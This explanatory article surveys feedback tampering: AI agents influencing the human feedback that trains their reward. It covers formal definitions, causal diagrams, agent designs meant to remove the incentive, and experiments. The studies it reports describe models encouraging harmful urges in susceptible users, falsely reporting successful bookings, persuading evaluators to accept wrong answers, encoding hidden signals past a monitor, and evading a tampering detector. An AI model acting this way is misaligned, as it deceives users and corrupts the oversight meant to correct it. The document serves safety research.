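# Feedback tampering: when an AI agent influences the human feedback that trains its reward

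## What counts as feedback tampering, and when it pays

Feedback tampering is a problem in AI safety in which an AI agent inappropriately influences the people or the data that train its reward function, the part of the system that turns behaviour into a score. Training pushes the agent towards whatever scores well, so an agent that can change how people score it may score highly while giving its users something they never wanted. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analysed the problem formally in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The group, from DeepMind and the Australian National University, released a first version in August 2019 and a heavily revised one in March 2021, and the two versions differ on what the problem includes.

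### Learning a reward from people

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment at each time step, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, actions that led to high reward become more likely. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. An ideal agent picks the actions with the largest expected sum of rewards.

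Nobody knows how to write a reward for "a helpful answer" in a line of code, as a programmer can for a board game, so developers often fit the reward to human judgments instead. They collect ratings, comparisons or demonstrations and use them to train a reward model, a learned function that gives the agent's behaviour a numerical score. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers from a language model, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

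The score the agent receives (the observed reward) can now differ from the score it would receive if the reward function matched what the user wants (the intended reward).

In online reward modeling, the reward model keeps learning while the agent acts. Initial feedback, D₁, trains the first reward model. People then see how the agent acts and give more feedback, D₂, which updates the reward model. This lets people correct a reward function that starts to produce bad behaviour, but it also lets the agent's actions influence how it is scored later. Many RLHF pipelines avoid this within a single round because the reward model stays fixed while the language model trains. Iterative RLHF reintroduces the problem because it repeatedly updates the reward model with feedback on the newly optimised system. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) lists iterative RLHF among the remedies for reward hacking.

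### Reading a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams to find where an agent could gain from influence. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else, such as states of the world or feedback. A solid arrow means one variable can causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

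The diagram is for locating instrumental goals, which are things the agent can bring about that in turn raise its reward. Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. If every path from the variable to reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent can gain from influencing it only by making it more informative, much as a driver gains from cleaning the windscreen.

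In the diagram for online reward modeling, one path from action to reward is A₁ → S₂ → R₂. Users intend the agent to follow this path, earning reward by improving the state of the world. Another path, A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → R₂, makes feedback tampering possible. The action changes the situation in which people give the feedback D₂, and that feedback changes the reward.

### The 2019 and 2021 definitions

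The 2019 version treats feedback tampering as a separate category from tampering with the reward function's code and tampering with its inputs. The agent tampers with feedback when it inappropriately influences the people or data that train its reward function. The word "inappropriately" matters because an agent that learns from people has to influence its feedback somehow, if only by acting where they can see it or by asking them what they want. Banning all influence would therefore prevent it from learning.

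The 2021 version places feedback tampering in a wider category, reward function tampering, which also includes direct edits to the code. Everitt and colleagues also replace the appeal to appropriateness with a test. A user who deploys a learning agent assumes, explicitly or not, that certain conditions will hold, and hopes that the reward function will then come to match the intended one. The agent tampers if it influences its reward function by making some of these conditions fail.

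Their example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. The initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks, but it switches to the correct setting if the agent crosses the user's tile. Two other tiles hold the reward settings, and stepping on one flips its value between −1 and +1. The conditions are that the agent must not walk around the user or step on the settings tiles. A standard reinforcement learning agent gains most by breaking these conditions. It sets both values to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. An agent that avoided the user without editing the settings would also be tampering, because it would prevent the correction.

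To apply the test, somebody must state the conditions. Everitt and colleagues accept that the same events may or may not be tampering, depending on those conditions and on which part of the environment one interprets as the reward function. Three cases from the 2019 version show how much the answer can vary.

In the clearest example, an AI system runs a city, learns from votes, and submits votes of its own. This is tampering under either definition. The user assumed that the votes would come from residents, which is no longer true. The system can do this without deceiving or even contacting any residents.

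Suggestive questions are harder to classify. An agent might ask its user what to do, in wording that steers the user towards a convenient answer. The user replies sincerely, and the record of the reply is accurate. Whether the agent has tampered depends on whether the user was counting on neutral wording, which few users will have specified. Every question frames a choice to some extent, so the definition alone does not settle how much steering counts as tampering.

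In another example, a social network wears down its user's judgment, so that the user comes to approve of things that a sounder judge would reject, though each click still accurately reports the user's approval. In the 2021 version, Everitt and colleagues discuss a related hypothesis from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". If this is true, and the intended task is to serve useful content, they regard it as tampering by systems already in use. The broken condition would be something like "the user's judgment stays about as good as it was when the developers decided to learn from it". Nobody can inspect a person's judgment the way an engineer inspects a database of votes, and in practice it is hard to tell a decline in judgment from a change in what the user wants.

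### Related failures

Other failures also end with a high score and a disappointed user, and writers do not use the names for them consistently.

In wireheading, the agent changes the reward function's code or output directly, without going through the feedback. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some of these models later rewrote their own reward function, at a rate below one percent in environments held out from training, according to the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026).

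Input tampering corrupts the information that the reward function receives, without changing the function or its training. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, and stop driving.

An agent can game its reward without interfering with the scoring. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, an agent earned more reward by going round in a small circle, collecting points from the same targets and crashing into other boats, than by racing. The score worked as designed, but it rewarded the wrong behaviour. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of this failure, which they call reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its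 expected return can never lower the expected true return. Their definition compares two fixed reward functions, whereas in feedback tampering the agent's actions change the proxy.

*Alignment Tampering* introduces one more term, for cases in which RLHF ends up reinforcing a specific undesired behaviour, such as promoting a brand. The reward function also shifts in these cases, but the shift entrenches the behaviour and is not aimed at maximising reward. The model need not be aware that it is in training.

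These categories overlap when a person does the scoring. In a real experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand so that a non-expert would think it was holding the object. The 2019 version lists this under input tampering because the evaluator was looking at a misleading scene. But if the evaluator's approval then trains a reward model, this is also feedback tampering, because the robot has added a false example to the training data.

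### A worked example

An appendix to the August 2019 version contains an example small enough to calculate by hand. A user wants either rocks or diamonds, each with probability one half. The agent can ask for feedback from an expert, who always says truthfully what the user wants, or from a "fool", who always answers "rock". It can also gather rocks, which always works, or search for diamonds, which succeeds 25% of the time. At each step the agent earns a reward of 1 if what it just gathered matches the most recent feedback, and 0 otherwise.

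An episode has three time steps and two actions. The agent starts with the expert. Suppose the user wants diamonds, so the first feedback is "diamond". The table compares two plans.

| | Search for diamonds twice | Ask the fool, then gather rocks |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Expert answers "diamond"; reward 0 | Expert answers "diamond"; reward 0 |
| Step 2 | Expected reward 0.25 | Fool answers "rock"; reward 0 |
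| Step 3 | Expected reward 0.25 | Rock matches latest feedback; reward 1 |
| Total observed reward | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total intended reward | 0.5 | 0 |

A standard agent, which maximises observed reward, asks the fool. Gathering rocks straight away would earn nothing, because the latest feedback would still be "diamond". Asking the fool is worth using an action because the reward rule applies the newest feedback, whoever gave it. Any reliable source of the convenient answer could take the fool's place, even one that isn't a person, such as the city system's own ballots.

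The same arithmetic works for longer episodes. Let the agent have n actions, and let each diamond search succeed with probability p. Searching every time earns np on average. Asking the fool costs one action and then earns 1 for each of the remaining n − 1. Tampering pays when

np < n − 1, that is, when p < 1 − 1/n.

With two actions the threshold is 0.5, well above the example's 0.25. With ten actions it is 0.9, and with a hundred it is 0.99. Corrupting the feedback takes one action, but the agent benefits at every later step, so a longer horizon makes tampering attractive even to an agent that is very good at the real task. If corruption took more actions, the main effect would be that tampering becomes attractive only at a longer horizon. With k actions needed, the threshold would be 1 − k/n, which still approaches 1 as n grows.

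The calculation assumes that the fool's answer stands for the rest of the episode. Suppose instead that the expert steps in after every m rewarded rocks, without penalizing the agent or using up its actions. The agent must then spend one action in every m + 1 on returning to the fool, and over a long episode tampering earns more reward when p < m/(m + 1). Frequent correction helps a good deal, because the threshold can't exceed that value however long the episode is. But agents that are bad at the intended task have the most to gain from tampering, and some would still do it under the most frequent correction. If the expert steps in after every rock, the threshold is one half, so an agent that finds diamonds a quarter of the time would go back to the fool each time.

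### The argument and its premises

Stripped of rocks and diamonds, the argument has three premises.

1. The agent's reward depends on feedback from people.
2. The agent's actions affect that feedback.
3. Training or planning optimises the agent for observed reward, over a span that includes this effect.

If all these conditions hold, the agent can raise the quantity it is optimised for by influencing the feedback, but each condition can fail. A fixed, hand-written reward does not depend on feedback, though developers turned to feedback because such rewards are hard to write. Completely preventing actions from affecting feedback is difficult, because people have to see some of the agent's behaviour to judge it. The span matters too, because with only one action left, the agent in the example would compare p with 0 and never ask the fool. The proposed designs against tampering mostly change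 what the agent optimises, so that it cannot increase its reward by influencing future feedback.

RLHF matches the premises less closely than the grid does. Everitt and colleagues model an agent that learns while it is deployed. They expect many of their results to carry over to training in separate phases, but leave the details to further work. When the reward model is fixed during a round, an answer cannot change the reward model that scores it, but it can affect a later one if people rate the answer and the rating enters the next round's data. The developers' training setup determines whether the optimisation counts any resulting gain in later reward.

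Even if every premise holds, it follows only that the agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper. A diagram can rule out such a goal but can't prove that one exists. An arrow from feedback to reward means that the reward can depend on the feedback, though in a particular system it may not. Everitt and colleagues mention one exception, where the current reward function already gives every state the maximum score and the agent therefore has nothing to gain. Showing that tampering would benefit the agent requires numbers, as in the example with the fool.

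### Whether trained systems aim at reward

The agents in the 2019 version are built to pursue reward. They use a model of the world to predict the outcome of each possible policy and choose the one with the highest predicted reward. A language model is instead produced by training, and Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training need not produce a system that aims at reward.

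In Turner's account, reward updates the system by strengthening the kinds of computation that led to it. For example, a trainer might press a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, which strengthens the robot's routines for spotting and picking up trash. If the robot later works out what the button does, its training still hasn't given it an urge to seize the button, because thoughts about the button have never led to reinforcement. A robot that has come to care about trash would also have a reason not to seize the button, since doing so would turn it into a system that no longer puts trash away.

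Turner anticipated the objection that training selects for systems with high reward, and answered that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that chiefly pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies reward in training, such as a clean floor. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly without planning through a model of the world. These methods include PPO, an algorithm common in RLHF.

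Several researchers disputed this in the comments below Turner's essay. Paul Christiano thought that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training will tend to find that policy. Lukas Finnveden argued that in RLHF the rating always differs slightly from any other sensible goal, so a system can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating. Steven Byrnes replied that this holds only if other things are equal, and that regularisation, for instance, could favour a policy that earns slightly less reward.

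Training can strengthen feedback tampering whether or not a model aims to obtain reward, so the dispute about aims matters less here than it might seem to. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as a process that strengthens patterns of computation according to the behaviour they cause. This process can favour a drive to obtain reward, but it can also favour a collection of narrow habits that each earn reward in their own context. A habit of wording answers so that raters approve of them would grow stronger even if the model had no concept of a rater. Turner's mechanism gives the same result, because the update strengthens flattery if flattery led to the reward. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites work in which RLHF made models more persuasive, so that human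 evaluators accepted incorrect answers more often.

This kind of selection works only on behaviour that turns up in training. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without certain hacks that would have earned reward because they never happened to try them. A model can easily stumble on a slight shift in tone. If a plan takes several steps and earns no reward until the last one, a model would be far more likely to find it by reasoning about what earns reward than by chance. So how elaborate the tampering could become still depends partly on what the model is aiming for.

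Some evidence suggests that training can push models in that direction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what its grader rewards, then compared their behavior. They applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. In one test, the model must either keep a promise to be honest with a supervisor or break it to complete a task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%. The same trend appeared on coding tasks, though its strength varied by task. Adapting to what a grader seems to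 reward falls short of trying to change what it rewards, but a model that adapts this closely already has part of what deliberate tampering would require.

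## Agent designs meant to remove the incentive

Everitt and colleagues look for ways to change what the agent optimises so that it gains nothing by tampering with feedback, however good at tampering it becomes. They don't rely on guarding the feedback, for instance by encrypting it or storing it on a machine the agent cannot reach, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most such defences. They analyse three designs, each of which removes the path in the causal influence diagram from the agent's action through feedback to reward.

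### Planning with the current reward function

An agent can judge all its plans by its current reward function. At each step, it predicts the states each plan would lead to, scores them with the reward model trained on the feedback so far, and adds up the scores. New feedback cannot raise these scores, because the agent does not use the updated model to judge its present plan.

New feedback will still change the agent's later actions, which matters to an agent that anticipates the change. For example, an agent that currently values rocks and expects a correction can predict that it will then stop gathering rocks, which is a loss by its current reward function. The diagram therefore still has a path from the agent's action to the feedback, then to its later actions, and then to reward. Paths through an agent's own later actions are normally harmless, but these actions serve a different reward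 function, so the diagram has to treat them as another agent's.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the result with a grid in which the expert and the fool both chase the agent to give it their feedback. The agent runs from both until one of them catches it and resets its reward function. After that, it flees only the other.

A TI-ignoring agent (called "TI-unaware" in 2019) plans as if it would keep its current reward function permanently. TI stands for time-inconsistency, the change in the agent's goals from one step to the next. In the agent's model of the future, later feedback has no effect on later actions, so the agent has no reason to seek feedback or to prevent it. The model is wrong, since feedback does change the agent's behaviour, but this mistake stops the agent from interfering with the feedback.

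Because the agent is indifferent, it learns from whichever feedback source it happens to meet, even a bad one. In the grid, a random walk reaches the expert much more often than the fool, and Everitt and colleagues advise designers to make sure correct feedback is similarly likely in real applications.

A TI-ignoring agent may also remove the user's ability to correct it. Suppose it can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. Even if it predicts that the user wants only a million diamonds and will change its reward function once it has made them, it starts the process, because its current reward function rewards diamonds without limit. To prevent this, the reward model must already give a low score to any plan that takes control away from the user. Training the reward model therefore has to take priority over improving the agent's plans.

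The design also requires the agent to query the reward function itself. Many agents instead learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received. If such an agent tampers by accident even once, an accurate prediction model will learn that tampering increases reward, which restores the incentive to tamper.

### Learning the user's preferences directly

In direct learning (called "uninfluenceable reward modeling" in 2019), the reward depends on what the user really wants. The agent cannot observe this, so it never knows exactly how much reward it has earned. It starts with a probability for each possible preference, treats feedback as evidence, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Feedback no longer directly affects the reward, because misleading feedback does not change what the user wants.

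An agent that reasons this way cannot plan to push its own estimate in a convenient direction. Write θ for a possible preference, D for the feedback the agent will receive and π for its plan. Then

E[P(θ | D) | π] = P(θ).

The left side is the agent's average future belief, with each possible answer weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. The right side is its present belief. The two are equal under every plan if the user's preferences are fixed.

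For example, suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. It can ask an informant who answers "rock" 90% of the time if the user wants rocks and 30% if the user wants diamonds. The agent expects to hear "rock" with probability 0.6, which would raise its probability that the user wants rocks to 0.75, and "diamond" with probability 0.4, which would lower it to 0.125. Its expected probability after asking is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, the same as before. The fool says "rock" whatever the user wants, so an agent that knows this learns nothing from the answer.

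This depends on the agent knowing how reliable each source of feedback is. The designers have to specify the likelihood, which is the probability of each piece of feedback given the user's preferences and the current situation. The agent in the model cannot learn it from data because it never sees the true preferences to compare the feedback with. The designers would have to describe correctly how people respond to every kind of pressure, trick and leading question.

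Everitt and colleagues expect an agent that gives the fool the same credibility as the expert to ask both and average their answers. In the worked example, suppose the designers specify that each source tells the truth 90% of the time. After the expert says "diamond", the agent is 90% sure of diamonds. Searching for them succeeds a quarter of the time, so each search is worth 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. If the agent asks the fool first, it expects an 82% chance that the fool will also say "diamond", and it expects to learn something useful if the fool disagrees. By its own calculation, each later action would then be worth 0.2925 on average. Asking uses up one action, so asking first is better than only searching for diamonds when the agent has five or more actions left.

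The fool then says "rock", as always. The agent's belief in diamonds falls to one half, and rocks now look better because they are so easy to gather. Asking the fool again would make the agent 90% sure of rocks. The identity holds throughout, because it concerns what the agent expects under its own model. It prevents the agent from deliberately deceiving itself, but the agent can still end up with false beliefs.

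If the likelihood is correct, direct learning has advantages over the TI-ignoring design. The agent has reason to keep the user able to give feedback and to avoid steps that are hard to reverse, since it may later learn they were mistakes. Everitt and colleagues also suggest making the agent ignore future changes to the likelihood, so that it won't resist designers who want to correct the likelihood.

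The agent can still gain from influencing feedback to make it more informative. The user usually wants this, but the objective doesn't restrict how the agent gets information. The agent could learn a lot by interrogating the user for hours or reading private messages, and it would refrain only if it already believed that the user objected strongly enough.

### Scoring by feedback from a safe policy

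Counterfactual reward scores the agent by the feedback people would have given had it followed a fixed, safe policy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write that reward function itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope had the agent never been switched on, changing the contents doesn't change its goal.

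To evaluate a plan, the agent predicts the states and feedback the plan would lead to and uses them to infer what the user wants. It then predicts the feedback that the safe policy would have received from this user. An ordinary reward model turns this hypothetical feedback into a reward function, which scores the states that the plan would produce. The agent's actions can improve those states but cannot change the hypothetical feedback.

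Everitt and colleagues suggest training a safe policy in an isolated simulation, only up to a modest level of competence. In the grid, this policy might stay in the left half, where it can meet only the expert. Modeling the reward is then easier than in direct learning, because the reward model can take the hypothetical feedback at face value.

The design needs a causal model good enough to predict what would have happened under a policy the agent isn't following, including how a person would have responded. Real feedback still informs this prediction, so the agent also needs to recognise when that feedback is misleading. The policy designated as safe must also actually be safe. If that policy visited the fool, the hypothetical feedback would be "rock", and the agent would assign a value of 2 to gathering rocks twice, even without asking the fool itself.

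Developers of question-answering systems can approximate the design more simply by deciding at random whether a person reads each answer, and training the system only on cases where nobody read the answer.

The table gives new values for the two plans from the worked example, where the user wants diamonds and the expert has already said so. The values assume that direct learning uses a correct likelihood and that a safe policy avoids the fool.

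| Agent | What decides the score of a rock at step 3 | Ask the fool, then gather rocks | Search for diamonds twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The latest answer, "rock" | 1 | 0.5 |
| TI-ignoring | The answer it had when planning, "diamond" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Direct learning | What the user wants, diamonds | 0 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual reward | The answer the safe policy would have received, "diamond" | 0 | 0.5 |

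All three designs choose to search for diamonds. Because their weaknesses differ, Everitt and colleagues suggest combining them in one system whose parts vote on actions or veto each other's proposals.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues ask which ways of learning a reward function an agent can manipulate. In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, while being a doctor gives a reward of only 1 under the doctor reward function.

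A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if it amounts to discovering facts about the world that already settle the right reward function. Formally, some rule must assign probabilities to reward functions R in each possible environment μ, so that after any history h

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

The child's actions can then reveal which environment it is in but cannot change the correct goal. Asking either parent is this kind of learning if the parents are certain to agree. Direct learning and counterfactual reward both meet the definition.

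A reward-learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy changes the reward function it will learn on average. Suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue, already knowing that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then picks the career by picking whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues liken riggability to the feedback tampering incentive that Everitt and Hutter described.

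Some processes are unriggable but can still be influenced. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's victory instead. Either way, it has an even chance of ending up with each reward function, so the average reward function stays the same. But the agent will choose the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

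A policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if another policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the agent might learn. One of their theorems states that a learning process is riggable if and only if someone could relabel its reward functions, in a way that preserves mixtures between them, so that the optimal policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Roughly, if the agent can steer what it learns, the reward functions can be changed so that the gain from steering outweighs any penalty for it.

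The child's case needs only a small change, a 1-point penalty for asking the mother under both reward functions. Asking the father now scores higher under either function, by 10 to 9 under the banker function and by 1 to 0 under the doctor function. The child still asks the mother, because asking her leads to the banker function and a score of 9, while asking the father leads to the doctor function and a score of 1.

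Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each move reduced the score by 0.1, and the mother's answer counted as correct. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the standard agent walked over to ask her and came back for the money, scoring 9.5. An agent using counterfactual reward went straight to the money and scored 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoided asking. Its goal therefore remained an even mixture of the two careers, and it took the money, which scored 4.9 under that mixture but −0.1 under the correct reward function.

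Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to rule out manipulation through uninfluenceable learning must therefore decide in advance what counts as "asking a parent". They also lose some of the freedom to correct mistakes, which is what made online learning attractive.

### Decoupled approval

These designs assume an agent that plans with an explicit model, and some need probabilities or counterfactuals that are hard to compute. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed a method that needs only a small change to standard training. A supervisor scores how good an action is, including its long-term consequences, so the agent can pick the action with the highest approval at each step. The agent draws two actions independently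 from its policy. It carries out one and sends the other to the supervisor, and training uses only the supervisor's approval of the action it sent.

Suppose an agent can work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. A standard agent gets feedback on the action it just took, so it receives 10 for pressing and 1 for working, and learns to press. If a decoupled agent presses half the time, the extra 10 points arrive in half the cases whichever action it asks about. Queries about working therefore average 6 and queries about pressing average 5, so working is still rated 1 point higher.

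The proof for policy-gradient training follows the same reasoning. Let δ(s, k) be the true approval of query k in state s, and let c be the corruption added to it. The expected update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)].

The gradient term ∇log π(k | s) is the direction that makes query k more likely. The corruption separates into its own factor because the action that causes it is independent of the query. The last factor averages to zero because making some actions more likely must make others less likely. This leaves the update that uncorrupted feedback would have produced.

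This method works only if the corruption adds the same amount to the approval for every query. Uesato and colleagues consider that too strong an assumption for many real settings, where some actions raise the approval for queries about themselves. A persuasive argument for one particular plan is a corruption of this kind. If the button added 10 only to queries about pressing it, and the agent pressed it with probability q, the average approval would be 10q for pressing and 1 for working. Training would then favour work as long as q stayed below 0.1, and pressing above that. This fits their suggestion that the method could still work while such actions are rare.

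Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built so that agents could physically tamper with their feedback. The world stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry. Moving one block corrupts the value for a single step, and moving the other corrupts it permanently. In the test task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

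| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true rewards it could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

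The agent trained on true rewards disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, even though it had nothing to gain from moving them. The decoupled policy-gradient agent did no worse than this accidental rate. Most of the improvement over standard training came from optimising approval one step at a time. Agents trained this way collected apples as intended but moved the blocks if they happened to pass close by, and decoupling made them do this less often.

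The detector's failure supports the argument against relying on guards. It caught all tampering by a standard agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. The results therefore show the effect of decoupling when approval is accurate, but not how well people could rate actions whose consequences they never see.

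### MONA and language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied short-sighted training to language models with a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Standard training credits an action with all the reward that follows it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what happens next. In the worked example, an agent trained this way gets nothing for asking the fool unless the overseer thinks asking is a good idea, because the later reward for rocks doesn't count towards that action.

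Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a standard agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, its immediate reward and the current approval. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, earning reward for each of its own tests that the code passed. The first step also earned reward if the tests were valid and correct, but nothing checked whether they covered the problem. Standard training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. Its observed reward was high, but it did badly on better tests it had never seen. With the same rewards, MONA produced a lower observed reward and better code.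 The starting point was somewhat artificial because the prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer so that there would be room for improvement.

In the other language-model experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. By design, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under standard training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch this. Changing the nationality on an application sharply reduced the standard model's performance but had no effect on the MONA model's.

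Farquhar and colleagues also tested agents in a grid where they could block a camera and then collect a reward twice. Agents trained over longer horizons learned to do this, but the fully short-sighted agent didn't.

The protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the approval was based on the result. The model being trained learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the problem returned. Keeping outcomes out also means that MONA cannot teach a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise as good. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged the risks from existing systems too limited to justify this drawback, and did not recommend MONA for them.

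MONA also does not address tricks that take only one step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Flattering a user takes only one reply, so the incentive to flatter remains. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with better ways for overseers to judge individual steps.

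## What language models trained on human approval do

A language model trained with RLHF can influence its feedback in two ways. Its messages in a conversation can affect the judgment of the person rating it. It also writes the answers that people compare, so its habits shape the data for the next reward model. Freezing the reward model during each round doesn't prevent either, because the reward model has already learned from any mistakes the raters made, and the next round will use new answers from the language model.

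### Manipulating raters

Companies can train on ratings from their own users as well as from paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated training on user ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle.

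| Setting | What earned a thumbs up | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking help, where the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Hearing that the booking went through | To claim success, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
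| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so MONA would remove little of the incentive.

At first, every simulated user gave gameable feedback, meaning feedback that the model could make positive through harmful or deceptive means. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of gameable users in the therapy setting to as little as 2%. A short description of each user suggested that they either depended on the chatbot or made their own decisions. The model learned to encourage harmful urges in the gameable users and kept giving everyone else sound advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not mark the gameable users as gullible. Training reinforces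 this split because it earns good ratings from both groups. Paid raters are harder to target individually, since the model usually knows nothing about them.

Two attempts to prevent this during training had limited success. Mixing in examples from public safety datasets did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped more. In the booking setting, however, the filter stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often failed to detect. Training still strengthens any rewarded tricks that the filter misses.

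Standard tests also missed much of the change. Williams and colleagues found that the trained models often scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user says or believes even when it is wrong or unwise. When 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference in scores. Adding safety data improved the scores but didn't fix the behaviour in therapy chats.

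No real users took part, and the researchers describe the setting with risky first steps as unrealistic. Their argument assumes only that a small minority of users reward harmful answers and that these users' messages give some clue to who they are. Real ratings offer some support for the first assumption. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at Claude.ai conversations in which the assistant risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. When users rated these conversations, they gave a thumbs up more often than the baseline rate. Users choose whether to leave a rating, so this result may not hold for users in general. On invented prompts, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

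### Human evaluators and deployed systems

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer about a long story, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

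| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on judgments of this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

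Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After RLHF, the models defended wrong answers about the stories with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

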